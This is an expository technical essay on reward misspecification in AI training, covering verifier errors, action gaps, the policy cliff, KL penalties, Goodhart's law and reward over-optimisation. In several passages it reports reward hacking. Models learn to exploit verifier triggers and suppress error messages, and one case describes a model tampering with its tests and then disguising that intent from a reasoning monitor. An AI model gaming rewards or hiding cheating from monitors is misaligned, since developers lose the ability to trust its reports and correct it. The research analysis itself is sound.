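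In examples from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. If evaluators too readily assume success when the log doesn't show whether the installation worked, training favours an agent that suppresses error messages. Training can also favour an agent that prints a long log nobody wants to read, to prove that the installation worked, if evaluators are too suspicious. Lang and colleagues also show that if developers know almost exactly what evaluators infer from the log, and the feedback leaves no other ambiguity about what the evaluators value, then the inferred value is nearly right for every course of action. This gives a uniform bound on the loss.

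Such guarantees are hard to obtain for language models. Developers typically compare the proxy with careful human judgement on a sample of replies, which lets them estimate the average error but not the maximum. Maximising the proxy can lose all the available value even when the average error is tiny. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely replies, and the proxy scores 999 correctly but overrates one worthless reply by ten points. The average error is only 0.01 points, but if the other replies are worth less than ten points each, a maximiser will always choose the worthless one.

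How much the average error can grow depends on how far the policy moves. If no reply becomes more than C times as likely as it was in the sample, the average size of the error grows by at most a factor of C. In the example, training makes the bad reply a thousand times as likely, and the average error rises from 0.01 to 10. The KL penalty discourages such concentration, but it limits the average logarithm of the ratio, not its maximum, so rare but enormous errors can still cause a large loss.

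### Random and systematic errors in a verifier

So far E has been a fixed function of what the system does. Verifiers and human judges also make random errors, which have a much milder effect. Training averages over many scores, so the relevant objective error is the expected proxy reward minus the true value.

Take a verifier that passes or fails each answer. Suppose it passes 20 per cent of wrong answers (false positives) and fails 10 per cent of correct ones (false negatives), and that nothing else about an answer affects these rates. A policy with true accuracy r then has an expected score of

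0.9r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.7r.

An accuracy of 0.5 scores 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.6 scores 0.62. The score is wrong almost everywhere, but it ranks policies correctly, so the best policy under the verifier is also truly the best and the loss is zero. The error at accuracy r is 0.2 − 0.3r, which varies by 0.3 over the full range of accuracies, so the uniform bound would allow a loss of up to 0.3.

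*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the general formula. The expected reward from the verifier is the true reward multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, plus the false-positive rate. Here the false-positive rate is 0.2 and the false-negative rate is 0.1, so the multiplier is 0.7. A common training method subtracts the average reward for a group of replies to the same prompt from each reply's reward. This removes the constant 0.2, but the multiplier still weakens the learning signal. If the two error rates add up to more than one, the multiplier is negative and training rewards wrong answers over correct ones.

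Learning from a weaker signal takes more data. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) shows how to undo the distortion when the error rates are known. In the example, a pass would count as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29, which makes the average reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The corrected rewards vary more, and the upper limit on the number of samples needed rises by the inverse square of the factor. The limit roughly doubles for a factor of 0.7 and rises a hundredfold for 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies two corrections of this type to language models and reports that both improve reasoning under synthetic and real verifier noise.

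The ranking argument also changes when training includes a KL penalty. Multiplying the reward by 0.7 without changing the penalty weight β has the same effect as raising β by 43 per cent, so the policy stays closer to its starting point unless the training method rescales rewards. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget.

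Their survey shows that tolerance of reward errors varies. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, the language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same overall factor. Preserving the ranking therefore leaves the optimum unchanged, but a given training run may not reach it.

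Now suppose that the policy can also answer in a second style, perhaps with a confident, well-organised explanation, and that the verifier passes 50 per cent of wrong answers in this style. False negatives stay at 10 per cent. The expected score is 0.5 + 0.4r. An accuracy of 0.5 in the second style scores 0.70 and beats an accuracy of 0.6 in the first, which scores 0.62. The second style would win at any accuracy above 0.3, so a maximiser could give up nearly half of its correct answers and still gain reward. (Switching style is a jump between options rather than a small displacement, and curvature does not determine when it happens.)

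An average error rate would barely reveal the problem. At these accuracies the verifier misjudges 14 per cent of answers in the first style and 30 per cent in the second. If only one answer in twenty uses the second style before training, the overall error rate in an audit at that point is about 15 per cent, but training then makes the second style more common.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of random and systematic verifier errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they could compare a deliberately faulty verifier with a perfect one. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the wording of the answer. Moderate random errors delayed training but had little effect on final accuracy. A systematic false negative that rejected correct answers in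 a particular format had the same result, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Systematic false positives had worse effects. When the verifier accepted every answer that contained the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it, and their accuracy stopped improving below the level reached with clean training. Once every reply earns full reward, the error cancels the slope of the true objective, and nothing pushes the policy towards correct sums. When the trigger was "python", the models began to write code-like text with an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with clean rewards. The false-positive rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

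The direction of an error also mattered. Egashira and colleagues found that false positives spread asymmetrically around the correct answer could cause collapse, while a symmetrical pattern with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. The displacement formula suggests why. A symmetrical tolerance flattens the proxy around the true optimum but gives it no slope there, so g is zero, whereas an asymmetrical one pushes the policy to one side.

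A policy does not always adopt a faulty style, though, even when that style would score higher. Gupta and Joshi report that policies in these experiments did not exploit a false positive that fired only half the time, because its advantage over ordinary answers was too small. Training reinforces a trigger only if the policy produces it often enough and it raises the reward clearly enough. The displacement formula and the comparison of scores both describe where the proxy's maximum lies, but a training run may stop short of it.

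Learned reward models have the same two kinds of error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses rewards that a system learns from human comparisons when it can only estimate the situation those comparisons refer to. One term in the paper's bound on the reward error vanishes as the number of comparisons grows. Another comes from the system's inaccurate model of the situation, and more comparisons do not reduce it. A developer who doubles the annotation budget may therefore estimate the reward more precisely but still have its peak in the wrong place.

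## Discrete choices, near-ties and regularisation

Curvature cannot describe a jump, such as a policy's switch to a confident style because the verifier is lenient towards it. The same problem arises wherever a system picks one action from a list, as when a bakery chooses between two recipes or a language model chooses its next token (a word or part of one). There is nothing between the options, so there is no slope and no peak with a shape. The *action gap*, the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions, takes the place of curvature.

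### The action gap

The bakery's two recipes have true scores of 7.0 and 6.1, a gap of 0.9 points. If the camera's error is always less than half the gap, the better recipe scores higher and the bakery loses nothing. A larger error can put the worse recipe ahead, and the bakery then loses the full 0.9 points, which is still within the 2ε bound. On a smooth peak, by contrast, even an error that tilts the proxy only slightly at the optimum causes some loss.

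A wide gap therefore protects against objective error, much as a sharp peak does. The resemblance is closer when a system makes many choices. Suppose the bakery picks a recipe every morning, and the better one depends on the day's flour. The dark recipe's true score minus the pale one's is equally likely to be anything from −2 to +2 points, and the camera adds 0.4 points to the dark recipe's score. The bakery picks the wrong recipe only when the pale one is better by less than 0.4 points. This happens one morning in ten and loses 0.2 points on average, so the average loss over all mornings is 0.02 points. Doubling the camera's 0.4-point bonus doubles both the number of mistakes and the average loss per mistake, which quadruples the overall loss.

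In general, the average loss is ½fb², where b is the bonus and f is the density of near-ties (in the example, a quarter of all mornings per point of difference). This is the formula g²/(2H) with b in place of g and 1/f in place of the curvature H. A system that rarely faces near-ties therefore behaves, on average, like one with a sharp optimum.

Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), proved a more general result for systems that act repeatedly and have two actions to choose from each time. The *value of an action* is the total discounted reward that follows if the system takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose that, in the situations an optimal policy visits, the probability of a gap between 0 and t is at most c t^ζ. The exponent ζ is large when near-ties are rare. If a system's estimates of all action values are within ε of the truth,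 and it always takes the action with the higher estimate, then

loss ≤ C × 2ε × c(2ε)^ζ.

The system can choose wrongly only where the gap is 2ε or less. Each such mistake loses at most 2ε, and c(2ε)^ζ bounds how often such gaps occur. The factor C accounts for mistakes adding up over time and for the possibility that a mistake leads into situations an optimal policy seldom visits. Without an assumption about near-ties (ζ = 0), the loss is proportional to the error. With ζ = 1, it is proportional to the square of the error, as on a smooth peak.

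Farahmand illustrated this with a walk along a chain of 500 positions, using a discount of 0.95 and an algorithm that improved its estimates iteratively. After k iterations, the largest error was roughly proportional to 0.95^k and the loss to 0.95^(1.85k). So when the error fell tenfold, the loss fell about seventyfold.

The benefit is smaller for a developer who knows only the average error. With ζ = 1, the exponent in Farahmand's bound is 4/3 for the root-mean-square error and 1 for the average absolute error, the latter no better than with no assumption about gaps.

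### The policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xingcheng Xu, 2025) treats text generation as a series of such choices, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. If two reward functions never differ by more than ε at any step, their optimal action values never differ by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The best attainable value therefore changes continuously with the reward, but the policy that attains it can change abruptly.

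Where one action is clearly best, small changes in the reward do not change the choice. By Xu's limit and the half-gap rule, a reward error smaller than (1 − γ)/2 times the gap cannot change the best action. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of one point, errors below 0.005 per step are safe. At an exact tie, this margin is zero. In the proof, Xu takes two tied actions, raises the value of one by ε and works backwards to a reward that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), and the raised action is now the only optimal one. A policy that was spread evenly over m tied actions then moves (m − 1)/m of its probability to the raised action, which is half for two actions and 90 per cent for ten. A tiny change can remove actions from the optimal set, but it cannot add one that was far from optimal.

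Ties are common in language-model training because many rewards are coarse. A verifier that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise rewards a long proof the same as a short one, and a lucky guess with a justification added afterwards the same as sound reasoning.

Xu calls one result of this the "clever slacker". In this case, the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part, such as credit for obeying the user's formatting instructions. The trained policy may reach a situation where one of the actions that are optimal for the training reward would do better on the missing part than the policy's usual behaviour does. The policy then earns strictly less true reward than it could, even though its training reward is as high as possible.

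As evidence, Xu cites experiments by Fu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 13.6 to 28.4 per cent, while the share of replies that obeyed all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. This fits an incomplete reward, but ties alone would not explain the fall, because a reward that does not depend on the constraints does not push the policy away from them. Perhaps correct answers were easier to reach in replies that broke the constraints, in which case those replies were never tied with the ones that obeyed them.

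The same sensitivity can be useful. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small extra reward is enough to make a chosen action strictly best among several that were tied, so a designer can add a *tie-breaker*. Aggarwal and Welleck, whose work Xu discusses, rewarded a correct answer with 1 and subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which the reasoning was longer or shorter than the prompt requested. The models learned to keep to the requested length, and at every length they were more accurate than a baseline that cut the reasoning off. This shows that a well-chosen second term can steer behaviour without reducing accuracy. It is weak evidence about infinitesimal changes, though, because missing the target by 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

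### When a jump is costly

Suppose the camera gives a plain cake and a nut cake equal scores, and a software update then adds 0.01 points to the nut cake's score. A bakery that maximises the score will switch entirely to nut cakes. If the panel likes both cakes equally, the switch causes no loss. If half the customers cannot eat nuts and the true rating drops from 9 to 4, the loss is five points. But the camera was already overrating the nut cake by five points relative to the plain one before the update, and the update only made the bakery act on that error.

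A jump in behaviour therefore does not in itself mean a large loss. The 2ε bound still holds at the jump, provided that ε measures the distance between the proxy and the true objective, not between two versions of the proxy. A tiny revision of the proxy can cause a large loss only if the proxy omits or misjudges something that matters and the tied options differ in it.

Some of Xu's cases are of this harmful kind. In coding experiments by Baker and colleagues, a model learned to tamper with the tests that decided its reward. The researchers then added a penalty for when a monitor spotted the intention in the model's written reasoning. The model cheated less, but when it did cheat, its reasoning looked innocent and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu interprets this as a jump between two strategies with similar rewards, but acknowledges that the size of the penalty is unknown. Concealed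 cheating is much harder for a developer to discover than open cheating, and the revised reward gave no credit for being easy to discover.

Xu also trained models with several rewards at once, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that processes text and images. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Two training runs used the same data in the same proportions and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. In another comparison, Xu kept all the reward models the same and removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Each change greatly shifted the scores on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training data.

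These experiments are suggestive at best. Xu shows the scores in a chart, gives no figure for the size of the reward change and reports no repeat runs with identical settings. Training is noisy, as Xu notes elsewhere, and two identical runs can produce different results, so a single pair of runs is not enough to distinguish a policy cliff from ordinary variation. Removing prompts also changes the data, not just the balance between the rewards. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

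### The KL penalty as added curvature

Developers can smooth out the jumps by changing what training maximises. With the KL penalty, the objective for a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π_ref),

where the sum runs over all possible replies y to a prompt, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference policy. The policy with the highest J is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the equation for r(y) and substitute the result into J. Most terms cancel, which leaves

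J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

So π* is the only optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π, π*).

Now suppose that r is the correct reward but training uses r + δ, where δ(y) is the error for reply y. By the same formula, training leads to a policy proportional to π*(y) exp(δ(y)/β). As long as the errors are small compared with β, the divergence between this policy and π* is about half the variance of δ/β. Multiplying by β gives

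loss in J ≈ Var(δ)/(2β),

with the variance taken over replies drawn from π*. An equal error on every reply has no variance and does no harm, just like the camera that gave every cake three points too many.

In this formula, β stands where H stands in g²/(2H). The second derivative of J with respect to the probability of a reply is −β/π(y), so raising β makes the optimum of the penalised objective sharper in the policy's probabilities. A given reward error then moves the policy less. The KL penalty in effect supplies curvature to a problem that had none. (Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularisation, a rival to the penalty, works on the sharpness of the proxy instead.)

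In an example with two answers, A and B, the true rewards are 1.00 and 0.98, and both answers are equally likely under the reference policy. The proxy reward for B is 0.05 too high, which is more than the 0.02 gap between the true rewards. The table compares training with β = 0.1 and training without a penalty. The loss is the expected true reward given up by not always choosing A.

| | Probability of A, correct reward | Probability of A, faulty reward | Loss, correct reward | Loss, faulty reward |
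|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |

With the penalty, the policy shifts about an eighth of its probability instead of reversing completely. The error lowers the penalised objective by 0.0031, and the approximate formula gives the same figure to two digits.

The penalty causes loss even when the proxy is perfect. The column for the correct reward shows that the penalised policy then gives the worse answer 45 per cent of the time. If the error of 0.05 is equally likely to favour either answer, the expected loss is 0.009 with the penalty and 0.010 without it. In this example, the penalty's main effect is to replace an even chance of no loss or a loss of 0.02 with a nearly constant loss of about 0.01.

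The penalty can reduce expected reward far more when the reference policy rarely produces the best reply. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the reference policy is correct once in 100,000 attempts. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but the resulting policy is still wrong 82 per cent of the time. More generally, the penalised optimum's expected reward can fall below the maximum by up to β log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the best reply. Raising β reduces the damage from reward errors but increases this bound.

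The loss in J also differs from the loss in true reward. To a first approximation, an error changes the expected true reward by Cov(r, δ)/β, where Cov is the covariance under π*. This change can be an increase. If the proxy overrates A rather than B by 0.05, the probability of A rises to 0.67 and the expected true reward goes up, because the error partly cancels the pull towards the reference policy.

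Xu's experiments used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. By the formula, a reward difference of 0.01 would then multiply the odds of one reply over another by e¹⁰. The real factor will differ because Xu's training method also normalises the rewards within each group of replies, but a penalty this weak may do little to soften a cliff.

Among replies with equal rewards, the penalised optimum keeps the proportions of the reference policy. If a model wrote nine replies in English for every one in French before training, and the reward does not depend on language, the ratio stays at nine to one. Xu therefore describes the penalty as a tie-breaker in favour of the original model's habits. This helps when the reward omits something the original model already did well.

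### Entropy and worst-case rewards

A close relative of the KL penalty is the *entropy bonus*, which pays the policy for spreading its probability evenly over the available actions. It amounts to a KL penalty with a reference policy that treats all actions alike. Training with such a bonus is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Xu proves that if the bonus has weight α and the reward changes by at most ε per step, the share of probability that moves in any situation is at most

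ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

For a single choice, γ is zero. In the example of A and B, overrating B by 0.05 has the same effect on the policy as overrating B by 0.025 and underrating A by 0.025, so ε is 0.025. The limit on the policy shift is then 0.125, and the actual shift is 0.124. The guarantee is much weaker for long sequences. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, a reward change of 0.002 raises the limit to 1, which permits a complete reversal of the policy.

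Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, offer another explanation of why such terms help. They imagine an adversary who replaces the reward r with another reward r′ to make the best attainable total as low as possible, but who is penalised for departing from r. They prove that a policy's highest achievable penalised score equals the outcome of this contest for any convex penalty on the policy, including KL and entropy. They also prove that the policy that maximises the penalised score is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward.

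For a single choice with an entropy bonus of weight β, the adversary's price is

β × (average of exp((r − r′)/β) − 1),

where the average gives equal weight to every action. In the example, the worst-case reward is 0.9905 for both answers: the adversary lowers A and raises B until they tie. This is no accident. The formula that Husain and colleagues derive for the worst-case reward makes all actions in a given situation equally good. Every policy is optimal for such a reward, so optimality for the worst case says little on its own.

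The equivalence is more useful as a guarantee that, under any other reward r′, a policy earns at least its penalised score minus the penalty the equivalence assigns to r′. In the faulty-reward example, the trained policy has a penalised score of 1.016 and the correct reward has a penalty of 0.032, so the policy must earn at least 0.984 in true reward. It earns 0.989.

The same inequality holds for a KL penalty if the average uses the reference policy's probabilities as weights. The exponential then determines which errors the guarantee covers. Suppose β is 0.1 and the proxy overrates a worthless reply that the reference policy produces once in 100,000 attempts. Overrating it by one point weakens the guarantee by only 0.022, but overrating it by two points weakens the guarantee by about 485, which makes it useless. The penalty can fail altogether when very large errors are not rare enough.

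Experiments on maximum-entropy training support a benefit, though for a different kind of error, noise in the observations. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. They trained ten models with exact observations at each of five entropy levels, including zero. They then added random noise to the observations and measured the proportional increase in cost.

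Some entropy made the controllers more robust on both systems. On the Lorenz equations, robustness kept improving as the entropy weight rose. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it improved up to an intermediate weight and then worsened, most clearly at the highest weight.

In these experiments the observations were noisy but the reward was correct, so they tested tolerance of faulty measurement, not of errors in the objective. The smoothing formula cannot explain the result, because Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues reduced the entropy weight to zero over the first quarter of training, after which all the models maximised the same objective. The early entropy bonus must have influenced which solution training found. The less robust controllers' action probabilities tended to be more sensitive to small changes in the network's weights, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a sharper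 optimum over the weights.

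## Large errors, where the curvature analysis fails

The loss formulas hold only near the true optimum. Strong optimisation searches far beyond that region and settles wherever the proxy reward is highest, even if the proxy is very inaccurate there.

Suppose the bakery's camera correctly gives a cake baked at 200 °C a score of 9, but gives 9.5 to raw batter sprayed with caramel colouring, which the panel would give 1. By the earlier formulas, the camera's score peaks at 9.45 for the fruit cake and 9.045 for the sponge. A bakery that compares every option by camera score will therefore sell coloured batter instead of either cake and lose 8 points, even though the sponge has a sharp optimum.

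### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when a regulator relies on them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the causal kind, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher simply changes the marks. In the adversarial kind, other agents exploit the measure for their own goals. The regressional and extremal kinds require only selection for a high score.

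*Regressional Goodhart* is the mildest. Suppose a bakery tests many recipes whose true scores average 6, with a standard deviation of 1. The camera misjudges each recipe by a fixed amount, unrelated to its quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The recipe with the highest score is probably good, but probably also overrated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for normally distributed true values V and errors E. The expected true advantage over the average is the advantage in score multiplied by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)), which is 0.8 here. A recipe that scores 9 therefore has an expected true score of about 8.4. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the expected true score would be only 6.6. Manheim and Garrabrant note that every inexact measure has this effect. A higher score still means a higher expected true value,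 though, so selecting harder never makes the bakery worse off on average.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection moves a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to ordinary cases when the real relationship bends further out. Or the conditions may change, as when the wind becomes too strong for a gauge to measure properly. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on data in which longer answers are better. It may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even past the length at which quality stops improving. With this kind of error, true value can fall while the proxy reward rises.

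### Heavy-tailed errors

The damage from selection also depends on how common extreme errors are. The distribution of an error E has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) P(E > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. The normal distribution has a light tail, and the probability of a value more than ten standard deviations above its mean is about 10⁻²³. By contrast, if the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, one value in a thousand is above 10.

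*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a proxy reward has a heavy tail over the reference policy's replies, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. To construct such a policy, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose, and it vanishes as t grows.

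With the 1/x³ tail and c = 10, raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds about the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003. In the second case, the reference policy might have written 99,999 of every 100,000 replies, so true value barely changes.

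Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning that the policy gains no true value over the reference policy, not that it does worse. The KL penalty can't rule such policies out. The formula for the penalised optimum divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's replies, which is infinite for every β when the reward is heavy-tailed.

Independent errors with light tails are harmless by comparison. The penalised policy multiplies the probability of each reply by exp((V + E)/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(E/β). If E is independent of V, the second factor does not change the distribution of V, so the policy reaches the same expected true value as it would with a perfect reward and the same β. For example, let V and E be normal with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and let β be 0.5. Training raises true value by 2 points with or without the error, which only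 increases the KL divergence from 2 to 2.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if V and E both have light tails, E is independent of V, and V has no upper limit.

Independence matters as much as the tails. In one of their examples, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has an error with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. It is right on average at every level of quality and exactly right about the best replies. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre reply with a large error than from an excellent reply, so selecting harder does not keep raising true value. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. The normal densities give 1, but the conclusion is the same.)

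Optimising the proxy can also reduce true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the proxy is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which law applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example in which large errors tend to occur where true value is small. Maximising the proxy then drives true value to zero, its minimum.

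Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The smaller, based on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, scored both random sequences and 16,000 replies from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates and found one with a reward of 2.24, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

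So these reward models are probably not heavy-tailed enough for catastrophic Goodhart, although a stronger search might find worse sequences. A light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Even with a heavy tail, training might not find the low-divergence policies in the theorem, and those policies cannot exist if the reward has an upper limit. But Kwa and colleagues expect errors in practice to depend on true value, in which case light tails are not enough to rule out catastrophic Goodhart.

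### Over-optimisation curves

Experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022 support that expectation. To get a true objective they could measure cheaply, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

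In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and
d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

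The curve for best-of-n is a parabola, in which b describes how the reward model's errors accumulate as the policy moves away from the initial one. It is not the curvature H of the true objective. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart alone would never make the true reward fall.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but left the true reward at that divergence unchanged, so its effect on the true reward was the same as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for their policy with 6 billion parameters as for the one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues also expected their models to be too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately and advised against extrapolating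 to stronger ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found similar curves for methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. As a stand-in for true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to human-written ones. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

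Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible reply has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the reference policy cannot exceed

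σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and say nothing about the rest. If p is 1, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and only 5.4 for a million. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM). Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

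They tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak true reward, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M explained 57.1 per cent. For this proxy, the experiment therefore supports slow growth more firmly than the square root specifically. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled replies, not policies trained by reinforcement learning.

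### Where true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the downturn geometrically for tasks with a finite number of situations and actions. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random.

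In these coordinates, expected reward is a linear function. The curvature H is zero and there is always an optimum at a corner, so the local formulas don't apply. The true reward and the proxy reward each increase in a fixed direction. If the angle between these directions is below 90 degrees, true reward rises as long as training moves through the interior in the proxy's direction. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one.

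Suppose the true reward is 2x − y and the proxy reward is 2x + y, where x cannot exceed 2 and y cannot exceed 4. The angle between their gradients is about 53 degrees. Training starts at (0, 0) and follows the proxy's gradient until x reaches its limit at (2, 1). This raises the true reward from 0 to 3. After that, the proxy can increase only if y increases, so training continues to (2, 4). The proxy reward rises from 5 to 8, and the true reward falls back to 0.

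Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping at the turn. If the developer knows that the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ, training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's steepest possible gain. When the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. Below the threshold, φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, so true reward may be falling. In the example, the steepest gain is √5, or 2.24, and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the way to (2, 1) and only 1 afterwards, so training stops at (2, 1).

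To see how often the downturn occurs, they paired randomly drawn true and proxy rewards in small simulated tasks such as grid worlds, and varied the strength of optimisation. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards and does not estimate how often the problem arises in practice. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of task. It loses this much because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most would still rise. The guarantee against a fall does not hold if θ is too small.

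### Proxies that leave something out

An error can also be large because the proxy omits part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with several valuable attributes that compete for limited resources. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes. If optimisation settles at a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because any resources spent on it could have raised the proxy instead.

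Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy's optimum is 7.07 for each of these two and zero for diversity and well-being. The total falls to 14.1, a loss of 5.9.

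If the omitted attributes can fall much lower, the loss can be much greater. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value eventually falls below any chosen level under two conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low minimum. This holds for every incomplete proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. They assume that raising any attribute uses up resources. Some real improvements benefit several goals at once, so the theorem describes a danger of hard optimisation at the limit of what is feasible and does not apply to every omission.

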